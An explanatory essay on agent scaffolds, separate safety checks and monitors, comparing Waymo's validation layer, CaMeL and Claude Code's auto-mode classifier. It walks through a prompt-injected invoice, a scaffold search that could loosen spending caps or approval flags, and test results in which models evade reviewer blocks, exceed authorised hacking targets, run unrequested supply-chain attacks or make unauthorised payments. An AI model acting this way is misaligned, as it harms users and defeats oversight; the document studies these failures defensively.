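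*HarnessX* also trains the model on the traces that the search produces, which added another 4.7 points. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trains an 8B model both to solve the tasks and to edit its own scaffold, without an outside proposer. It reports results comparable to Meta-Harness on text classification. Training moves the skill of writing scaffolds into the model's weights, but the scaffold itself is still code.

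The system in *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with only a starting function and access to a model and tools, with no loop or strategy. It collects a group of failed tasks, traces which functions ran in each, and uses an optimizer model to fix the failures together. The optimizer may change only the starting function and functions in the traces, though it may also add a few helpers. If the repairs lower the success rate on a separate set of tasks, the system undoes them.

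The automatically written scaffolds resemble the scripts that plain loops replaced. The optimizer puts parsing, error recovery, query refinement and the decision to stop into code, and reserves model calls for questions of meaning. On two tests of web research and website use, these scaffolds made 76.0% to 91.8% fewer model calls than an ordinary tool-calling agent. They had the highest average success rate in five of six settings. On the website tasks, a 4B model succeeded about 45% of the time in the automatically written scaffold and 6.7% of the time in the tool-calling agent.

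This is the reverse of absorption, and the reason is mostly economic. An agent that handles thousands of similar refunds doesn't need to work out the same steps each time. The reported savings leave out the cost of producing the code, so they matter most for work that repeats often. The code may also make the agent less flexible. The success rate on the website tasks was almost the same with the 4B model as with a 120B model, so the code may leave a stronger model little room to do better.

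### What a reviewer can read

A reviewer can read a hand-written routing rule and predict what it will do with a new request. A learned router has no such rule to read, but it can log each request and the model that received it. From the log, a reviewer can see that the router has started sending medical questions to the cheapest model, even if nobody can say why. ChatGPT users see little of this record. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Issue: Silent model downgrade / incorrect model routing*, a user reports that a debug panel showed a request for GPT-5.6 Thinking and an answer from GPT-5.5-mini. Nobody has verified the complaint, and the cause may have been an ordinary usage limit, but without the panel the user would have had to guess from the answer which model wrote it.

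When the model picks tools from a list, the log contains the call and its arguments, but not the other tools the model nearly chose. Any explanation the model gives is hard to check because it is more text from the same model. An orchestrator like Nvidia's also records which models it called, but its reasons for calling them are just as hard to check.

Automatically written scaffolds give reviewers more to inspect. Those from Meta-Harness are 100 to 1,000 lines long, and Lee and colleagues point out that a reviewer can spot a hard-coded answer in code but not in weights. The search log also records the proposer's reason for each change. These reasons are guesses, and several plausible ones led to lower scores in the Terminus-KIRA run, but people can test them.

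Readable code helps only if someone reads it before it runs, and a search can change more than its developer intended. *HarnessX* treats the rules against looping and overspending as one of nine parts of the scaffold, and its search edits all nine. A part attached just before a tool call may also change the flag that marks the call as approved. If the score counts only completed tasks, a candidate that loosens a spending cap may win, because the cap's only effect during the search is to stop some runs. *Meta-Harness* instructs its proposer not to modify certain files, but file permissions would be safer because the proposer could not ignore them.

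## Waymo: a learned driver behind a separate safety check

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses trained models for most driving decisions, much as Tesla does, but separate software checks each path the models propose and can reject it. Developers who want a capable language agent with hard limits are asking for roughly the same arrangement. Waymo's is probably the largest version in daily use, with more than 4,000 cars in 15 American cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*.

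### One model with readable parts

The fullest public description of the design is Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a post from December 2025. The driving model has three parts. A sensor fusion encoder combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) and reacts quickly. A vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes more slowly. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is physically clear, and the vision-language model signals that the car should turn around or take another route. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's trajectory.

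Waymo trains these parts end to end, and they exchange learned vectors instead of data in a format chosen by programmers. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that no list of variables an engineer could write down would be enough for a good driver.

The model also produces structured representations, including objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. Waymo uses them to check safety while the car drives, to run simulations efficiently and to score behaviour during reinforcement learning. Engineers can also test perception separately by comparing the model's list of objects with what was in the scene.

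The full model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo distils it into a smaller student model with a similar structure. A "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" then checks the trajectories the student generates.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, a post from August 2026, describes the safety check as "AI-based". The check uses techniques such as reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI to test plans against hard physical limits and traffic laws, so Waymo's hybrid is more than hand-written rules around a neural network.

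The post doesn't specify which part of the check is learned. A trained component might estimate whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb, while a fixed formula decides whether the car could still stop. An engineer could then read the formula and prove something about it, provided the estimate is right. Alternatively, a trained network might make the whole judgment. The checker would then be another model whose reliability Waymo can measure only by testing, and it would help mainly if it made different mistakes from the driver.

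It is also unclear how separate the layer is. According to the December post, the decoder that generates the trajectories also generates signals for validating them. If the layer relies on the driver's list of objects, both will miss any object absent from that list. Neither post reports how often the layer rejects a trajectory, or what the car does when that happens.

### A simple controller that can always take over

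The idea of supervising a complex controller with a simple one is older than modern self-driving cars. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s, and Sha set out the general argument in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A Simplex system has a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers can verify thoroughly, and a small program that selects which one to use.

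Engineers first work out the recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe. The complex controller stays in charge unless its next action would take the system outside that region, in which case the simple controller takes over. Sha's best-known example is the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used control laws from the older 747.

The safety proof covers only the simple controller and the switching rule, so nobody has to understand the complex controller. This makes the design attractive for neural networks. But the switch has to happen before something goes wrong, while recovery is still possible.

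For a car, the simplest recovery controller just brakes. Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems, turned this into a formula for a safe following distance. It is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua introduced in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017):

d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

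Here *v* is the car's speed, *u* is the speed of the car ahead, *ρ* is the response time, and *a* is the car's maximum acceleration before it responds. The car can brake at a rate of at least *b*, while the car ahead might brake at up to *B*. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

Take a pedestrian standing in the road, so that *u* is zero, and a car that holds its speed until it brakes, so that *a* is zero. At 15 m/s (about 34 mph), with a response time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs

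15 × 0.2 + 15² / (2 × 6) = 3 + 18.75 = 21.75 metres

Suppose the learned driver proposes a path on which the car is still doing 15 m/s when it is 20 metres from the pedestrian. The checker rejects this path because even full braking from that point would leave the car moving at about 4.6 m/s when it reached her. A path that slows the car to 14.3 m/s by the same point would pass. The checker therefore has to test the later points of a path before the car gets there.

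The required gap is shorter behind a moving car. If the car ahead is also travelling at 15 m/s and might brake at 8 m/s², it would still cover about 14 metres before stopping, so a gap of 7.7 metres is enough. RSS also has rules for cutting in, right of way and places with limited visibility, where a car should allow for someone it can't see yet.

### What the calculation takes for granted

A few lines of code can do this arithmetic. The hard part is supplying what the code needs.

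First, the proposal has to be in a form the checker can evaluate. A trajectory gives the car's position and speed at each moment. A network that outputs only the next steering angle and acceleration doesn't show where the car will be in three seconds, so the checker would have to predict the rest of the path.

The safety check also needs a rule that someone can write down, which is easy for stopping distance but hard for considerate driving outside a school. Even the stopping-distance rule depends on a judgement about the road. If rain cuts the available braking to 4 m/s², the required distance grows from 21.75 to about 31 metres. Always assuming rain makes the car too cautious on dry roads, while always assuming a dry road lets the check pass dangerous paths when it rains.

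The checker also needs reliable information about the situation. If perception places the pedestrian at 22 metres instead of 20, the checker approves a path that will hit her.

Finally, the car needs something safe to do after the checker rejects a plan. Braking usually works if the checker acts early enough, but a car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash behind it.

### Nvidia and Mobileye keep a second system

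Nvidia's driving software has a more capable fallback. Nvidia calls it a dual stack because it pairs a conventional, safety-certified perception and planning system with an end-to-end one. The end-to-end system runs Alpamayo, a model that takes in images and language and outputs driving actions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the CES trade show in January 2026 that an evaluator lets the end-to-end system drive when it is confident and otherwise returns control to the conventional one. The software debuts in the Mercedes-Benz CLA.

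This is close to Sha's design. Marco Pavone, Nvidia's lead researcher on autonomous vehicles, said in a company announcement that end-to-end systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification". Engineers can't verify the parts of such a system one by one and then infer that the whole is safe. They can still verify the classical stack that way, and it can keep driving where a simpler fallback could only brake. But Nvidia has to maintain a complete conventional planner, the component that Tesla deleted. The CLA is also an easy test of the arrangement, because a human driver still has to supervise the car.

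Mobileye's leaders, Amnon Shashua and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, argue for a "compound AI system", in which several components have separate jobs, partly because a network that imitates people picks up their bad habits, such as rolling stops. Mobileye builds one perception system from cameras alone and another from radar and lidar, so that a fault in one is less likely to affect the other.

Its safety design has a primary component that makes a proposal, a guardian that accepts or rejects it, and a fallback whose proposal the car uses if the guardian rejects the first. A majority vote wouldn't work here, because if one component proposes passing an obstacle on the left and another on the right, the average of the two paths would hit the obstacle.

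With the guardian, the system as a whole fails only when at least two of the three components fail together. A bad proposal gets through only if the guardian wrongly accepts it or the fallback is also bad. A good proposal is lost only if the guardian wrongly rejects it, and that does harm only if the fallback is bad as well. If each component fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that the system fails is

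3p² − 2p³

With *p* at 1%, this comes to about 0.03%. The result depends heavily on the three failing independently. In heavy rain, all three may fail at once, and the real figure could then be much closer to 1%.

### Tesla's and Wayve's reply

Tesla and the British company Wayve present their systems as single networks and expect the simpler design to win. According to Understanding AI, both appeal to Sutton's bitter lesson. Wayve adds that a single network adapts more easily to new cities.

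On this view, a separate check is unnecessary once the driver is good enough, and may make a good driver worse. In Elluswamy's puddle example, the driver sensibly swerves into the empty oncoming lane only when it can see far enough ahead, but a checker with a flat rule against crossing the line would force the car through the water. The checker can only reject proposals, not improve them, so its mistakes limit how well the car can drive.

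A rough calculation shows when the harm from needless stops would outweigh the checker's benefit. Suppose the driver proposes one dangerous path in a million, and the checker catches 99% of those but also wrongly rejects ten safe paths per million. About ten of every eleven interventions are then needless. If a dangerous path does one unit of harm and a needless stop does a thousandth of a unit, the checker is still well worth having, because it prevents 0.99 units per million paths and causes 0.01. If the driver becomes 100 times safer and the checker stays the same, the two amounts are about equal, and any further improvement in the driver means the checker does more harm than good.

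Waymo's arrangement could therefore be temporary if learned drivers improve much faster than checkers. That may be one reason Waymo builds its checker with AI, since a checker that interprets a scene more accurately should reject fewer safe paths.

The calculation leaves out the checker's value as evidence of safety. A company has to make its cars safe and also show that they are, and Dolgov considers a single network "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale, partly because it is hard to validate. His colleague Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they did not meet its safety bar. Waymo hasn't published that comparison. Axios also points out that Waymo's recommended standards favour a company with its long head start.

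Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system". Understanding AI could find no details on how it works, but Wayve has written elsewhere about an emergency reflex that it improves in simulation and that could use data from additional sensors. This might be a trained part of the driver instead of a separate check. Still, Wayve evidently thinks emergencies need special treatment.

### A good record that doesn't isolate the checker

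Waymo's latest safety figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026. According to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*, Waymo's cars had 0.42 injury crashes per million kilometres, 82% fewer than the estimated 2.34 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, or 55 fewer crashes.

These last two numbers imply about three serious crashes, compared with the 58 that the human benchmark predicts. With so few crashes, random variation alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%, even if the benchmark is exactly right.

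Waymo calculated the figures itself. It bases the human benchmark on police reports and mileage from the places where it operates, and adjusts for location and road type. Because people don't report every crash, it also applies a correction, which Clubic gives as 32%, to injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about three quarters. The comparison excludes freeways, comes from cities where it rarely snows, and can't account for every difference, such as the time of day.

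An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, supports the general result. It examined about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes, although in Austin Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

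Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics object to the comparison because it sets new cars with expensive sensors against everything people drive, including old cars. They think it mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works. If they are right, the result would support simple checks, because automatic emergency braking overrides a driver by much the same calculation as the pedestrian example.

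But the crash figures can't show how much Waymo's own check contributes, because other factors may also prevent crashes. The cars have three kinds of sensor, and Thirumalai says visibility was far better with all three than with any removed. Detailed maps give the car information about a junction before it arrives. Waymo chooses where and in what weather the cars operate, and remote staff respond to queries from the cars. The learned driver has also changed a great deal. Waymo's totals go back to 2019, so they cover many versions of the software, and the IIHS data end a year before Waymo described the current design.

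To isolate the checker's effect, Waymo would have to run the same driver through the same scenes with the checker on and off. Le Large and colleagues came close to this in simulation with Mosaic's shared checker, but their system also combined two planners.

A low crash rate can also hide bad behaviour, such as driving past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Infobae reports that Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that summary dashboards can work as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents.

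### Recalls in 2025 and 2026

In these two years, Waymo filed six recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In each, the cars did something that a working check on traffic law or physical safety should have caught. Most of the fixes were software updates or changes to where the cars could drive.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Over 1,200 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers at low speed, 16 times |
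| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on past stopped school buses |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Could slow without stopping for deep flood water |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones, 13 times in the listed events |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes, 11 times |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Could move off against an officer's signal to stop, with one collision |

The December 2025, May 2026 and June 2026 filings don't mention the validation layer. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the layer had no rule for these cases, had the wrong information, or gave another rule priority. In each case, though, the system as a whole let the car go ahead.

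The barrier collisions in the first recall look like perception failures. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Waymo recalls 1,200 self-driving cars following minor collisions* reports that NHTSA described some of the barriers as "clearly visible objects" that a competent driver would avoid. A stopping-distance rule would reject a path through a chain, but only if the car detects the chain. These collisions date from 2022 to 2024, so they may be weak evidence about the current checker.

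Waymo's cars had long included a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 a software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

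A physical limit would not catch this, because the path past the bus may be clear. The law is easy to write down, since the car must stay stopped while the lights flash. But the software gave priority to another reasonable aim, keeping out of the bus's way. Waymo's fix reversed that priority. The change to prediction had also altered the effect of a feature that nobody had touched, which is a risk in any system where one part relies on another's output.

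Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. Austin's school district had documented 23 by late January, according to Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. In one of them, the rule was correct but the car received a wrong answer. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

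In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations had happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

The last recall in the table followed a collision that involved a different gap in knowledge. In May 2026, an officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Crossing vehicles then hid him from view. Once the way ahead looked clear, the car moved off and hit another vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that the software had recognised the signal but stopped applying it while the officer was out of sight. A checker that judges each path only by what the sensors currently show would make the same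 mistake, so it also needs to remember orders that still apply.

Sometimes no path is safe by the time the danger appears. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and estimates from its own model that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. With the braking assumed in the pedestrian example, a car needs 6.3 metres to stop from 17 mph and 2.6 metres from 10 mph. A safety check could have helped only by slowing the car before anyone was visible, which requires a rule about how likely a child is to be behind a parked car near a school. NHTSA is examining how Waymo's cars are meant to behave in such places.

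In the flood recall, the car detected the danger but responded wrongly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road that detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and carried on. The filing doesn't explain why it didn't stop. Stopping in the lane of a fast road is also dangerous, and it can cause problems elsewhere too. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists robotaxis that shut down during a power cut among Waymo's problems in San Francisco.

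Waymo didn't have a final software fix for the flood problem when it filed the recall. On the day of the incident, it used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This moves the decision earlier, before the car has to judge how deep the water is.

Waymo used similar restrictions after the freeway incidents, with less success. In April 2026, six cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. In May, seven more drove between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to the cars failing to recognise the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo suspended freeway driving, updated the software and resumed on 25 June.

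Between 1 October and 6 November, eight Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes. Waymo then restricted freeway driving to keep its cars away from such closures, but three more entered a construction zone on 9 November. Two days later, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from all its freeways as an "imminent hazard", and Waymo halted driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. It was still working on a remedy when it filed the recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

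The complete ban is far easier to apply correctly than the narrower restriction because it requires knowing only which road the car is on, not where lanes will be closed. But it also keeps the cars off every open freeway.

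## Permission rules and data-flow limits around agents

Developers of language agents face much the same choice between broad and narrow limits as Waymo did on the freeways. CaMeL, a research design from 2025, bases its limits on where each piece of data came from, which ordinary code can track. Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, uses a second model to judge whether an action is dangerous.

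### An invoice with a planted bank account

Suppose an office manager tells her agent to pay the invoice that Hartley Plumbing emailed today, but an attacker has changed the email to request payment to a different bank account. In a plain loop, the model reads the email and then writes the payment request, so the attacker's words may influence anything it does next.

Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL to prevent this by splitting the work between two models, a pattern that the programmer Simon Willison had proposed. The privileged model sees only the manager's request and writes the whole plan as a short program before anything opens the email. The quarantined model reads the email but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes every tool call. Here the program could be:

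```
1  email   = inbox.latest(sender="Hartley Plumbing")
2  invoice = quarantined("Extract the amount and account", email)
3  payments.send(to=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

The email can't add a step, such as forwarding the manager's inbox, because the program already exists when the quarantined model reads it. But this doesn't protect line 3, where the step is right and only the account is wrong. As *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the design, explains, CaMeL therefore attaches a record to every value, listing its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the arguments and their records to a policy, a Python function that returns "allow" or "deny". The manager's company might write this one:

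```
def may_pay(to, amount):
    if sources(to) <= {USER, SUPPLIER_REGISTER} and amount <= 1000:
        return ALLOW
    return DENY
```

The `<=` in the first condition means that every source of the account number must be on the short list. This number came from the email, which isn't on the list, so the function returns `DENY` and no money moves. The function doesn't consider whether the email looks genuine, so a more convincing forgery makes no difference.

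Systems that track data in this way normally combine the records cautiously. If the program computes *z* from *x* and *y*, then

sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Combining the planted account number with a reference the manager typed therefore doesn't make the number trustworthy. Likewise, a summary of two confidential files may be sent only to people who are allowed to read both.

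The policy would also block the payment if the plumber really had changed banks. The manager would then have to phone him and update the supplier register. A better plan would take the account number from the register and only the amount from the email, so the planted number would never reach the payment tool.

### What CaMeL guarantees, and at what cost

If the interpreter, the records and the policies are correct, text in an email or web page can't add a tool call to the plan or send data where a policy forbids it. This guarantee doesn't depend on how well either model resists manipulation, just as the proof for a Simplex system doesn't depend on the complex controller. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) contrasts this approach with defensive prompts and fine-tuning, which offer no formal guarantee and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

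Trained resistance has become very good, though. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of automated attacks hidden in outside content, up from 96.23%. When Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, allowed up to 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one succeeded was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Repeated attempts improve an attacker's odds against a trained model, but they achieve nothing against CaMeL unless a policy has a gap.

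Researchers usually use AgentDojo to measure how much these limits reduce task completion. The benchmark scores agents on completed tasks and resistance to planted instructions. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the drop in completed tasks as comparatively modest, and finds CaMeL much more secure than three simpler defences, including one that filters the available tools.

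Some loss of usefulness is unavoidable, because not every task can be planned in advance. The privileged model can't write a plan for "Do whatever the landlord asks in her latest email" without knowing what the email says, and CaMeL forbids letting the email set the plan. Work that changes direction as it goes, like tracing a software bug, has the same problem. Scripted research agents also have this weakness, but in CaMeL the model writes a new script for each request.

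Better models may therefore reduce the overhead of CaMeL's scaffolding without making it redundant. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that this overhead will fall as models get better at planning and writing code. It also extends the design to multi-agent systems, where a planted instruction can travel from one agent to the next. Each agent receives the instruction as tool output, so CaMeL treats it as untrusted every time.

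*CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. The original policies apply to one call at a time, which is awkward for limits that span several calls. For example, the shop using the refund agent wants to make at most one payment per order and to eventually pay every approved refund. If a plan refunds the same order twice, a check on the whole program could reject it before the first refund goes out.

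The guarantee doesn't cover several kinds of harm. In the invoice example, the policy lets the amount come from the email, because otherwise nobody could pay an invoice automatically. An attacker could therefore raise it from 480 to 980 and stay under the limit. Checking the amount against a purchase order, if there is one, would help. The email could also lead the quarantined model to report falsely that the invoice had already been paid, and no policy applies to text that the manager only reads.

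CaMeL also trusts the privileged model's plan. If that model misunderstands the request or has goals of its own, only the policies can block the bad plan, and they may not if all its data comes from trusted sources. Finally, someone has to write a policy for every tool that matters and keep the supplier register accurate.

### Claude Code: from permission prompts to a classifier

A coding agent often has to read an error message before it can decide what to do next, so a plan fixed in advance doesn't suit it well. Claude Code checks individual actions instead. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it originally asked the user before every file write and shell command by default.

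This makes a person the checker, but people stop paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of requests, and a later count put the figure at 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high rate isn't alarming in itself. But by June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

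A sandbox avoids the interruptions without judging commands, but Anthropic found it laborious because each new capability has to be configured. Any task that needs the network or the host computer also breaks the isolation.

Auto mode adds a learned classifier to fixed permission rules. The rules first allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, and edits inside the project folder, which a reviewer can inspect and undo through version control. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier, a language model that decides whether to block the action. In the version Anthropic first described, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

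The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the same evidence more carefully. Both see the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text its tools returned. The agent therefore can't talk the classifier into approving an action, and text from a malicious web page can't reach it directly. This restriction also leaves the classifier without some useful facts, such as whether a job number came from a search result or the agent made it up.

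Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff, 52 real cases where the agent went further than the user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage prevents about 810 needless blocks in 10,000 calls, but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

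In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's prompt, but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

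A needless block usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands the decision to the user. If no user is present, it ends the run.

### Compared with a tired reviewer

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more permission requests.

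The testers were working in an artificial environment with nothing to lose, so developers guarding a real database may do better, but that is unlikely to account for a gap of 75 points. Anthropic's counts imply that the testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed, and that both missed 110. Adding a tired reviewer to check what the classifier allowed would therefore have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

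Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

Harder tests gave more mixed results. Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier against a first set of attacks, the classifier's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a different stress test, which deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's permission and needlessly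 blocked 19.8% of the others. The account is secondhand, and another Claude model did most of the grading. But a high miss rate is plausible, since unclear permission is also where Anthropic's own classifier failed most.

In that test, 93 of the 253 actions never reached the classifier because fixed rules let them through. Among those that reached it, the miss rate was lower but still 70.3%. Some of the misses therefore came from rules that were too permissive rather than from classifier errors.

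A prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs shows that a checker's value depends on the agent's own training. None of the 720 attack attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks switched off, the average success rate was only 0.09%, so auto mode's classifier could prevent very few successful attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol was more vulnerable, and OpenAI's comparable reviewing model reduced the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has updated that reviewer since the test.

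### When a rule becomes a classifier

A classifier's main advantage is that it can catch actions nobody thought to forbid. In one of Anthropic's examples, the classifier blocked Claude's attempt to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. A developer writing a list of forbidden commands would probably not have included the publishing command, which is harmless in most other contexts.

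In exchange, developers get an error rate where a rule would give a definite answer. Suppose an agent attempts one overeager action in every 1,000. With a miss rate of 17%, about one in every 5,900 actions is an overeager one that gets through. An agent with no credentials for the production database, however, cannot delete it, no matter how many actions it takes. The miss rate may also rise when the agent changes, because a new model may exceed its permission in ways that are rare in the old test set.

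Editing a classifier's instructions takes no longer than changing a payment limit, but only a new test can show the effect. Correcting rolling stops in Tesla's learned planner has the same drawback.

Anthropic has added "hard denies", categories of action, such as sending private code outside, that the classifier should never approve even if the user asks. A hard deny is more flexible than a network setting that permits only listed addresses, but less certain, because the classifier still has to recognise that an action falls under the ban.

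The auto mode classifier moves the judgement from a person or a list into a model's weights, but it remains a separate check that the agent can't skip, so it hasn't been absorbed in the strict sense. The check isn't fully independent when both models belong to the same family, because they may misread a vague instruction in the same way. Mobileye's calculation that a second opinion greatly reduces failures assumes that the two don't share errors. Anthropic writes that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

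### Restraint in the model itself

A developer could instead train the agent to rarely propose forbidden actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model's alignment as the main defence against harmful behaviour and monitoring as an additional layer.

OpenAI has some evidence that this works. In simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, it counted how often models caused harm that the user hadn't approved. It ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, meaning instructions about when to stop and ask. The figures are percentages.

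| Outcome | Sol | Sol with policy | Astra | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data leaks | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Destructive actions | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Astra did slightly better without the policy than Sol did with it. Much of what the prompt used to achieve has apparently moved into the weights, which is absorption in the strict sense. Even with the policy, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of cases. These tests were deliberately difficult, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower. But the policy is only text that the model reads. If the payment tool itself required an approval code, the remaining unauthorised transactions would go through only if the person approving them made a mistake.

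Training also affects how an agent responds to a refusal. In another OpenAI test, a reviewing model blocked an action. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs and Astra in none. When the obstacle was a warning or an access error in the workplace software, Sol kept looking for another way in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. An imperfect checker is more useful when the agent accepts refusals, because the agent makes fewer repeated attempts to get past it.

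### Two tests that ranked the models in opposite order

OpenAI's best-known evidence of restraint comes from a test it developed after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Testers give the model extremely difficult hacking exercises and place a tempting target outside the assigned one. In its launch post, OpenAI reports that Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in 0%. The system card gives 55.4% for Sol at maximum reasoning effort.

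The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got quite different results when it gave the models difficult security exercises in a fully simulated environment and switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack, which targets software that other people's programs depend on, in 29.2% of runs. Sol did so in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

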